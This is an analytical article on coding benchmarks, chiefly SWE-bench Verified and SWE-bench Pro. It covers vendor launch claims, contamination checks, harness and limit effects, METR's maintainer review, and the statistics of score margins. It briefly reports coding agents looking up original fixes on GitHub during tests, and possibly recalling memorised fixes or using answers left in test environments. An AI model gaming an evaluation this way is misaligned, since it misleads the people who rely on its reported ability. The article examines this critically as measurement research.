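Press coverage of Opus 4.7 gave SWE-bench Pro more prominence than SWE-bench Verified. Noqta opened with the model's 10.9-point gain on SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* also led with that test, comparing Opus 4.7's 64.3% with 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview.

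### What other coding tests did they report?

No developer in the table relied on SWE-bench Pro alone. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also reported a score of 74.6% on SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs. OpenAI said in a footnote that it left out 40 of the 237 problems because they did not run on its infrastructure. In the worst case, counting all 40 as failures would lower the score to about 62%, though the model might have solved many of them.

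OpenAI's later launches also reported scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, a little over four months, OpenAI's score rose by 3 points, or about 22 tasks, on SWE-bench Pro and by more than 20 points, from 62.2% to 82.7%, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, the new model is 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-bench Pro but 2.2 points behind it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 "matches or outperforms" the earlier model on SWE-bench Pro, and emphasised that it responded faster.

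When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it also reported results on Expert-SWE. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes this test as an internal evaluation whose tasks would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI had promised in February to build new evaluations, and a private test of long tasks fits that plan. The test's drawbacks are that the table has no scores for Anthropic's or Google's models and outsiders cannot inspect the grading.

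OpenAI also made SWE-bench Pro less prominent in the GPT-5.5 launch. The benchmark was in the opening results table for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but for GPT-5.5 OpenAI moved it to the full results further down, where Claude Opus 4.7 scores 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scores 58.6%. MCP Atlas, a test of tool use that Opus 4.7 also led, appears only in the full results. An OpenAI model has the best score in every row of the opening table. OpenAI gave no reason for this, but it appears to have chosen to open with the tests it had won. The post's text still cites the 58.6% as an improvement on earlier models.

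Anthropic supplemented the public tests with results from customers. In Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.7, the head of the code-editor company Cursor reports that the model cleared 70% on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, against 58% for Opus 4.6. The Japanese internet company Rakuten reports that Opus 4.7 resolved three times as many production tasks as Opus 4.6 on another private test. Such tests may be closer to the customers' daily work and are less likely to have leaked into training data. But these results are endorsements in a launch post, given without the tasks or details needed to check them.

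Anthropic also reported that its own engineers generally found Mythos Preview much better at working on code autonomously. Its reliability engineers, who keep services running, were more critical. They found that the model often mistook correlation for causation and, when asked to explain an outage, tended to settle on one root cause where several factors had contributed. They concluded that it could not be left alone to fix problems in a live system. The model resolved 77.8% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, but the benchmark does not measure these weaknesses because each task starts from a written description of what needs to change.

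### How did Anthropic check for memorised solutions?

The jump to 77.8% raised the question of whether Mythos Preview had been trained on the answers. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of online notes on the system card, says Anthropic's gains survive "aggressive contamination filtering". The card itself analyzes the issue at length.

According to the same notes, Anthropic had a Claude model examine each patch and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that it came from memory. The model checked for code that matched the original word for word and for distinctive comments that appeared in both. Anthropic instructed it to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check used fixed rules to search for verbatim matches.

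Anthropic then excluded the tasks whose probabilities were above a cutoff and recalculated the score on the rest. A cutoff of 0.5, for example, would exclude the tasks whose patches the judge rated more likely than not to be memorised. Repeating this at many cutoffs shows how much the result depends on the choice of cutoff. *Section 6*, another page of the notes, reports that SWE-bench pass rates stayed stable across all the cutoffs and that Mythos Preview had the highest pass rate at each one.

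This is fairly good evidence against the simplest form of cheating by memory. A patch copied from the original fix will almost always pass, so if copied patches had made up much of the score, removing them should have lowered it. Anthropic's check also relates more directly to the reported score than the one OpenAI published in February, because it looked for signs of recall in the patches the models submitted, while OpenAI had questioned models to find out what they could recall.

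However, a judge that checks for copied text will give a low probability of memorization when a model has memorized the original developers' approach but implements it with different code. This matters more for SWE-bench Pro, where patches are long and knowing the approach may help more than knowing any particular line. Anthropic also used one of its own models as the judge, which makes it more valuable for an outside group to repeat the check.

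Anthropic did drop another test over contamination. It found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test of visual understanding, in its training data and could not easily write new questions of equal difficulty, so it left the results out of the card (*Section 6*). For CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, it did write new variants, and Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on those (85.1%) than on the originals (83.2%). Anthropic apparently kept a test if it could argue that memorisation had not distorted the comparison. That may be why it kept SWE-bench Verified, though the company did not put it that way.

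### What did the footnotes to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mean?

Anthropic gave less detail for Opus 4.7. It wrote in a footnote to the launch post that its screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that the model's "margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds" when every problem with signs of memorisation is excluded.

Anthropic's published 64.3% appears to include the suspect tasks. The footnote suggests that Anthropic excluded them to check the comparison, although *SWE Atlas* says Anthropic left them out of its headline numbers.

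The claim also covers only the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, which come from the same company and may well have trained on much of the same code. If both had memorised the same 50 solutions, removing those tasks would lower both scores and leave the gap about as large as before. The footnote therefore supports the statement that Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6, but not that 64.3% is the right score for Opus 4.7, and it does not establish how far Opus 4.7 is ahead of a model from OpenAI.

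OpenAI drew attention to the issue a week later, marking the SWE-bench Pro row in its GPT-5.5 results with an asterisk. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, written within about two weeks of the two launches, reports that OpenAI flagged the memorisation problem in its release notes. The post argues that Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 is "NOT real". Anthropic had not published which problems it flagged or what Opus 4.7 would score without them. The post adds that readers could not assume GPT-5.5 was free of the problem just because OpenAI had pointed it out in a rival.

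The objection to the missing numbers is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Opus 4.7 solved about 470 of the 731 public tasks and GPT-5.5 about 428. If Opus 4.7 had solved every flagged task and GPT-5.5 still scored 58.6% on the rest, Anthropic would have had to flag about 100 tasks, 14% of the public set, for the two models to score equally on the remaining tasks. If GPT-5.5 had also solved most of the flagged tasks, its score on the rest would fall too, and Opus 4.7 might keep its lead. The published figures don't show whether the lead was real. Anthropic could have largely settled this by publishing the number of flagged tasks and Opus 4.7's score without them.

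In a later comparison of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, R&D World marked the whole SWE-bench Pro row "Memorization concern", a warning about contamination. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark two months earlier, partly because it suffered less from contamination. R&D World described Humanity's Last Exam without tools as the largest "clean" lead for Mythos Preview.

### Who had the highest score?

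Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, 20.1 points above GPT-5.4, the best competitor in Anthropic's comparison. Later launch tables often omitted the model. Anthropic had restricted access to it because of its cybersecurity abilities, and OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 instead. Anthropic chose rivals in a similar way for the Opus 4.7 launch, using the best reported versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that were available to developers through an API. The highest SWE-bench Pro score in the GPT-5.5 results was 64.3%, 13.5 points below the Mythos Preview score Anthropic had published two weeks earlier.

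The developers measured these top scores themselves. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, where Scale publishes its own runs, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 61.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 59.1% and the first Muse Spark at 55.0%. Each score has a margin of error of 3 points or more, and the ranges for the top two overlap. The leaderboard doesn't include Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Scale's leaderboard includes several Chinese models with freely downloadable weights: Qwen3-Coder at 38.7%, MiniMax 2.1 at 36.8%, Kimi K2 at 27.7%, DeepSeek V3.2 at 15.6% and GLM-4.6 at 9.7%. Scale tested these models itself, so their scores are not evidence that their developers had adopted SWE-bench Pro or followed OpenAI's advice. The same applies to Meta's place at the top.

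In July, OpenAI reported that the best score had risen to 80.3%. That was 2.5 points, or about 18 tasks, above Mythos Preview's April result, and higher than any score in the launch table.

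## How did leaderboards, researchers and commentators respond?

Most of the published responses accepted that SWE-bench Verified could no longer separate the best models. They agreed less about how many of its tasks were faulty, and so about whether models had reached its limit. Two weeks after the announcement, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the hidden tests. This is a separate problem, which moving to SWE-bench Pro does not fix.

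### What the leaderboards did

The SWE-bench team had just rerun its own leaderboard, testing every model on SWE-bench Verified with the same simple harness and prompt. On 19 February, four days before OpenAI's post, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because the labs had not produced them. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 at 75.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.6%. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%, and the model in tenth place still reached 70.0%.

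The top four models all used the same harness and finished within six tasks of each other. DeepSeek V3.2, in ninth place, was 6 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. On Scale's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, the same two models were 30 points apart. Some of that larger gap may reflect how well each model worked with Scale's harness, but it still gives anyone who ranks models a reason to prefer the newer test.

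The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that publishes a dashboard of AI capabilities, switched to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that models were nearing the ceiling of older tests and that developers were already moving to the new one. CAIS wanted a clearer signal for tracking progress and for discussions of AI safety. It ran the models itself in one harness, and its results include GPT-5.4, so it can't have published them before March. The switch is good evidence that SWE-bench Pro was becoming the standard, but not that anyone outside Scale had found it sound, because CAIS didn't give the fairness of the hidden tests as a reason for switching.

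Epoch AI kept its page for SWE-bench Verified but now labels the test "Flawed". It gives no date or reason for the label, so it is unclear whether it was responding to OpenAI. On 12 February, shortly before the announcement, Epoch AI upgraded its harness and re-evaluated the most important models. It made a further small update on 6 March.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had dropped SWE-bench from its index long before February, according to Latent Space. It used SWE-bench Pro for a time but later replaced it with a test called DeepSWE, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports.

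### How much of SWE-bench Verified was broken?

Despite the label, Epoch AI still cites its 2025 estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, well below the 16.4% from OpenAI's audit.

The lower estimate extrapolates from 40 hard tasks that Brand and Denain examined, 35% of which they judged invalid. If the same rate holds for all the tasks that none of their five chosen submissions had solved, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. They reached 10% by assuming that the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved. They judged strictly to get an upper bound. For example, they counted one task as invalid because the issue described a problem with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes.

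OpenAI started from a larger group of hard tasks and found faults in a larger share of them. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, about 48 of its 138 tasks would have been faulty, or just under 10% of the benchmark, but OpenAI counted 82. At least six engineers examined each task, so they may have caught faults in the other 34 that a smaller review would have missed. Alternatively, OpenAI's reviewers may have been stricter still. Aggarwal and Hu's later estimate that 23% of the tasks had overly strict tests makes the first explanation more likely.

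The creators of the original SWE-bench gave an estimate closer to Epoch AI's. Latent Space reports that they put the highest achievable score at 87% to 95%, which implies that 25 to 65 tasks were unsolvable. By their estimate, a model could still solve another 30 to 70 tasks beyond the best February score, whereas OpenAI's count left room for about 13.

Over the next two months, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored above the ceiling that OpenAI's audit implied, which seemed to prove the creators right. Memorised fixes may explain part of these scores, but the benchmark could still register a large improvement. Much of it was probably real, because Mythos Preview also did far better than earlier Claude models on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

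### Had the test worn out, or was it faulty from the start?

Two days after the announcement, *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* (Sawers, 2026) quoted two researchers who supported the change. Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research and a co-author of the SWE-bench Pro paper, agreed with OpenAI's criticisms about ambiguous tasks, contamination and the limits of grading with narrow unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). Liu called these problems "core motivations" for building the newer test.

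Scale had an interest in agreeing with OpenAI, which was recommending its product. But Liu's account fits the design that Deng and colleagues had published five months earlier. In its launch announcement, Scale also complained of inconsistent test set-ups, in which a badly configured machine can make a correct solution look wrong. SWE-bench Pro still kept the original developers' unit tests, and Liu described it only as "one step" towards more reliable evaluation.

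The other researcher, Yu Su of Ohio State University, wrote that "every benchmark has its shelf life" and saw the turnover as a sign of progress. Sawers agreed and expected models to eventually saturate SWE-bench Pro too.

This describes saturation and contamination well, since both get worse as models improve and a test circulates. It fits the faulty tests less well. The hidden tests for pylint-4551, for example, were unfair from the start, but such faults mattered more as scores rose. A ceiling of about 84% made little difference to the ranking when the best agents solved 20% of the tasks, but by the time they solved 80%, faulty tasks made up a large part of the unsolved ones. Mia Glaese of OpenAI made much the same point to Latent Space, saying that the benchmark had been strong when it came out but had begun to measure whether an agent could "correctly guess how to name a specific function".

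A newer, harder benchmark is the answer if benchmarks simply wear out. But if their faults are there from the beginning, someone needs to audit the replacement before everyone adopts it, and OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro only after recommending it.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

In a study published on 10 March, METR examined whether a real project would use a solution that passes the hidden tests. The study did not address whether those tests are fair to models.

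METR recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 and four Claude models wrote the pull requests, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The newest of the Claude models was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

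METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it had been at the time. The maintainers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written the patch, either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook the lack of new tests, which projects normally require, so the review was lenient towards the models in this respect.

Maintainers don't always agree about which patches are good enough to merge. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with patches accepted for 34% of the tasks would have an adjusted score of 50%.

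On average, the five models passed the hidden tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have merged their solutions for about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. METR put the adjusted gap at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear whether the gap was growing, and METR called its evidence on this weak. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

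Some of the rejected patches did not properly fix the issue, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Many worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that had not solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in this respect.

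METR thought that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it did not conclude that models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. The study covers only three projects and one harness. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the models look worse. More recent models may do better.

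METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. This assumption is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which had just reported overly strict tests in 35.5% of the tasks it examined. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and METR found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI had audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR found one case in 27, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Merging also requires more than working code, so a patch that fails only because of an unfair test may still be too badly written to merge.

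### Why fairer tests would not close the gap

Repairing every overly strict test in SWE-bench Verified would let more correct patches pass, including some that a maintainer would send back, so the gap between passing and merging could widen. Adding tests where coverage is low would help more, because the new tests would catch some patches that leave the bug in place or break something else.

Neither repair deals with code quality. Hidden tests run the code and check what it does. If a model copies 40 lines from another part of the project instead of calling the existing function, the output is the same and the test passes. A maintainer would object because every later change to those lines would have to be made in two places.

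SWE-bench Pro has the same limitation because it grades patches the same way, but METR's results don't show how large the gap would be there. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with 107 in SWE-bench Pro, and a longer patch gives a model more chances to write code that a maintainer would reject. But SWE-bench Pro's interface sections specify some of the design for the model.

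OpenAI's researchers were aware of this when they recommended the test. Glaese told Latent Space that people who work with coding agents care whether the code is clean, easy to maintain and written the way their team likes to solve problems, and that these qualities are harder to measure.

Other companies have since tried to measure them. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, whose dataset dates from June 2026, combines tests of behaviour with measures of quality based on each codebase's existing practices. Snorkel AI also objects to the long descriptions in SWE-bench Pro, citing the Open Library task about Google Books, whose instructions run to 6,008 characters and mention about 39 names from the code. Its own benchmark gives models shorter, more natural requests. These leave the model free to choose its own function names, so an AI agent writes tests to fit each submitted solution.

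Cognition, the startup behind Devin, went further towards METR's standard. For the first version of its FrontierCode test, open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would merge a solution. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.8%.

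These tests measure something closer to what users want, but they depend more on judgement. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so another group of maintainers might well have written different criteria. Snorkel AI's method adds a risk, because the agent that writes the tests can make mistakes.

### Should a competitor choose the test?

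In February OpenAI, which sells coding models, recommended that its rivals use SWE-bench Pro. Latent Space called the decision a great service to academia and industry, and "an authoritative move that only OpenAI could have made". The praise has some merit, since OpenAI had paid for the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified and was criticising its own work. OpenAI also did not lead Scale's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, which suggests it was not choosing in its own favour. But it could still have chosen badly, and it had published little of the evidence behind its choice.

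Ganhotra (2026), in the *Communications of the ACM* article *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Verified the most visible case of a problem that researchers had pointed out for years. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which the people who run a leaderboard would have to publish audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume and their checks for leaked answers. They would also report a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

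If developers followed this rule, it would matter less who had recommended a benchmark, because anyone could check the reasons for the recommendation. SWE-bench Pro would not have satisfied the rule in February. However, models could train on a detailed public account of what the hidden tests require, so the people who run a benchmark would have to withhold some details or replace the exposed tasks.

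Developers who buy these tools can also rely less on public rankings. On 1 July, Microsoft (2026) argued on its developer site that a leaderboard alone cannot distinguish a model that is better in general from one optimised for the benchmark. It advised developers to try models on tasks like their own, which may involve private code that no model has seen. Testing on such code avoids most of the contamination problem, but a small trial gives only a rough answer. If a model solves half of 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, more than the gap between the first and tenth models on the SWE-bench team's February leaderboard.

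## Why does one model get several different SWE-bench Pro scores?

OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2, while Scale's leaderboard lists the same model at 29.9%. A third-party coding agent called CCA reached 59% with GPT-5.2, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro (public)*, a page that collects results. All three figures are supposed to be resolve rates on the public set. But a score also depends on the harness, the limits on turns and cost, the reasoning effort and the hardware, and tables often list only the model's name beside it.

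### What happened when Scale raised its limits

A model works on a task in turns, each time issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. One version of the SWE-bench Pro paper gives the limit for the first runs as 200 turns. Scale AI corrected this in a note of 3 October 2025, saying that the limits were 50 turns and $2 per task and acknowledging that these had held the models back. Scale then repeated some runs with a limit of 250 turns and no cost limit. The revised paper by Deng and colleagues reports both sets of results for two of the models.

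| Model | 50 turns, $2 per task | 250 turns, no cost limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 41.8% | +15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | +25.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had been 8 points behind GPT-5 and was now level with it. The paper's failure analysis suggests why it gained more. The judge model put 187 of Sonnet 4's 295 failed submissions in the category "other", which often meant that the agent had exceeded a cost or time limit. It put only 70 of Claude Opus 4.1's 681 failed submissions in that category.

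The revised paper also shows that GPT-5 was run at medium reasoning effort when it first topped the table with 23.3%. This setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. High effort added 2.6 points under the same limits, and might have added more without them, since longer reasoning uses up the $2 budget faster.

Scores sometimes differed even under the same stated limits. Deng and colleagues first published 36.3% for GPT-5 without the cost limit, which they marked as an initial result, and the figure later became 41.8%.

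Scale Labs' leaderboard still mixes these conditions. According to its footnotes, models in the greyed-out rows were allowed 50 turns and had a cost limit, while the others were allowed 250 turns with no cost limit. A star marks models that Scale ran in mini-swe-agent, a simpler harness than SWE-agent, and the top five models all have a star. Deng and colleagues found the two harnesses comparable, but they cite only Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence.

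Some of the rankings are hard to explain by differences between the models. GPT-5.2 is 12 points below the older GPT-5. GLM-4.6 scored 9.7%, although its predecessor, GLM-4.5, scored 35.5% in Scale's first runs without the cost limit. A tighter limit or a faulty set-up is more likely to explain a drop of that size than a decline in the model's ability.

### How much does the harness matter?

CAIS used Terminus-2, a harness whose only tool is a command line, and gave every model 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and up to 100 minutes per task. It also hid each project's later history and blocked GitHub, because some agents had looked up the original fix. The table compares CAIS's results with Scale's and the developers' own.

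| Model | Scale | CAIS | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 is 7 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on Scale's leaderboard and 6 points behind it in CAIS's test. Neither group has an obvious interest in the result, and both tried to treat the models equally. Running every model in the same harness removes one source of unfairness, but that harness can still suit one company's models better than another's.

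To check its set-up, CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. GPT-5.4 rose to 54.7%, 3 points below the score OpenAI had reported. GPT-5.4 mini scored 50.7% against a reported 54.4%, and GPT-5.4 nano scored 52.1% against a reported 52.4%. CAIS reproduced OpenAI's scores reasonably well, but all three of its results were lower, which may be partly because access to fixes was blocked.

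In the same test, GPT-5.4 nano scored almost 15 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, enough to pass the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2. CAIS puts the gap between the two harnesses at 25 points for GPT-5. OpenAI's models have probably had more practice with tools like those in Codex than with a bare command line.

Results from late 2026 suggest that the strongest models' scores depend less on the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on a revised set of 642 tasks. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for the weaker model Inkling. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference. The harness had more effect on the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write)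 used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

Other benchmarks, where scores are further from the maximum, give mixed results. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of engineering work on the systems that run AI models, found no benefit from the developers' own harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% in mini-swe-agent and 73.6% in Codex, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-swe-agent and 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The larger gap is about three of the benchmark's 53 tasks. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), one harness trailed the best by 10.3 points with a Qwen model but by 2.1 points with a DeepSeek model, so no fixed correction can convert a score from one harness to another.

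Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the choice of agent harness as a trade-off. Testing what the best systems can do requires products such as Claude Code, but these make results harder to reproduce. For a customer who will use GPT-5.4 in Codex, a score in Codex is more informative than one in Terminus-2, but it is less useful for judging whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better model.

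### Attempts, machines and edited tests

A model's score can differ between runs even if nobody changes the set-up. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The variation remained substantial even with the models set to choose their most likely output each time.

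Some developers average several runs to reduce this noise. AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5's 52% as an average of five attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 54.2% as a single attempt. Unlike averaging, reporting the best of several results favours a model. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports the better of two harness results for each of two rival models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. This is generous to the rivals, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of a model tested in only one harness.

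Hardware affects the score because the model runs the project's code while it works. If a container has no spare memory, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that was going well. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an engineering post from Anthropic, reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the largest and smallest hardware allocations. Time limits also affect scores. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit on 78 of the 642 tasks. Its unfinished patch passed on 65 of them, but the other 13 make up more than a third of all its failures.

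The tests also changed. On 9 February 2026, Deng and colleagues removed some outdated tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025. A month earlier, they had repaired grading scripts that ran for too long on one project. Removing hidden tests can raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI published a score of 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex four days before the February change and 57.7% for GPT-5.4 a month after it. If OpenAI used the latest version of the tests each time, the removals could account for some of the 0.9-point gain.

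### The gap between public and commercial code

A score also depends on which set of tasks the model attempted. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, recorded Scale's public and commercial leaderboards on 14 September 2026. Scale had run four models in mini-swe-agent on both sets, so those four are the best to compare.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
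| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores lower than GPT-5.4 on the public set and higher on the commercial set. But its lead there is only 3.7 points, and with 276 tasks the margin of error for that difference is about 8 points.

Morph's own table is also easy to misread because it pairs public and commercial scores from different runs. It lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on public tasks and 9.1% on commercial ones, a difference of almost 34 points. But the 9.1% dates from the first runs, when Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public set, so the like-for-like drop is 8.5 points. The table likewise pairs GPT-5's 14.9% on commercial tasks with a public score of 41.8%, although its public score in the first runs was 23.3%.

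### How large does a lead have to be?

Even if two developers used identical set-ups, their scores would depend on which 731 tasks Scale happened to choose. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For 60% on 731 tasks this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 731), or about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.6 points either way. Most of the margins on Scale Labs' leaderboard agree with this formula, but the 2.15-point margin for GPT-5.2 is too small, because the formula gives 3.3 points for its score of 29.9%.

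The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both vary. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two scores near 60%, that gives a margin of about 5 points.

A chart from Quesma (2026), dated 6 April, ranks GPT-5.4 third with 57.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex fourth with 56.8%. The 0.9-point lead has a 95% interval from −4.2 to +6.0, so either model could be ahead. The chart also ranks Claude Opus 4.5, run in Claude Code, above the newer Claude Opus 4.6, with 55.4% against 53.4%. That order reflects differences in set-up and chance at least as much as differences between the models.

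Sources disagree about which model scored 80.3% when Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 launched in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that score for Fable 5, against 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. R&D World's table, taken from Anthropic's system card, lists 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5, which uses the same base model with more safeguards. By either figure, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about 11 points, which is far too large a gap to be sampling error given the 4.4-point margin of error.

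These margins are calculated as if the two scores were independent, although both models attempted the same tasks. A set that happens to be hard is hard for both, so part of the error cancels out. Whether a lead is significant then depends on how many tasks only one of the two models solved. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex is about seven tasks, which would be statistically significant only if fewer than about ten of the 731 tasks were solved by just one of them. That is very unlikely, because even two runs of the same model can differ on more tasks than that.

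### How much of the rise to 80.3% came from better models?

In July, OpenAI wrote that frontier models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. The first figure is Scale's result for GPT-5 at medium effort under the tighter limits, and the second matches Anthropic's result for Mythos 5. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the system card's scores generally used maximum effort and were averaged over five trials. The 57-point gain therefore includes the effect of changes in how the developers ran the test.

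GPT-5 went from 23.3% to 41.8% when Scale gave it high effort, more turns and no cost limit. That gain of 18.5 points, almost a third of the rise, did not require a new model. Claude Sonnet 4, which was also on sale when the benchmark came out, scored 42.7% under the looser limits, so the benchmark would have started with a best score above 40% if Scale had used those limits from the beginning.

The other 38.5 points come from both better models and the move from Scale's harness to a developer's own set-up. No one has published a score for Mythos 5 under Scale's conditions, so the effect of the set-up has to be estimated from other models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% when Scale tested it and about 52% when Anthropic did, a gap of 6 points. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 41.0% when Scale tested it and 56.4% when OpenAI did, a gap of 15 points. Subtracting these gaps leaves 23 to 32 points for better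 models, or roughly 40% to 57% of the total rise.

This is a rough range, not a confidence interval. Harness effects differ between models, and if Scale ran GPT-5.2-Codex with a turn limit, the calculation counts that limit twice. In Anthropic's own results, the score rose 28 points, which is within the range, from 52% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80.3% for Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both scores are averages over five attempts, but Anthropic may also have improved its set-up between the two.

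So better models probably account for about half of the rise, which is still a large improvement for such a short time. Some of that half may not reflect better coding, because newer models may also have been better at recalling fixes or finding answers left in the test environment.

### What a launch post has to state

To compare scores, a reader first needs to know which set of tasks the developer used, how many of them it ran, and the date or version of the hidden tests. A score on the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, for example, can't be compared with one on the original 731. Epoch AI reports such details clearly for SWE-bench Verified, stating that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks, one with an amended test, and estimating that leaving out the others would move GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points.

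The post should then give the exact model and reasoning effort, the harness and its version, the tools and internet access, the processors and memory, and the limits on turns, tokens, cost and time. Epoch AI, for instance, stops a model after 2 million tokens, not counting text it rereads from a cache. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a summary of Anthropic's post on hardware, advises scepticism about differences below 3 points when a developer has not documented its configuration.

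A score also depends on the number of attempts and on whether it is their average or the best of them. Publishing a margin of error helps, but publishing results for each task is better, because anyone can then count the tasks on which two models' results differed. Dan and colleagues released results for each task and listed every score with its model, effort setting and harness.

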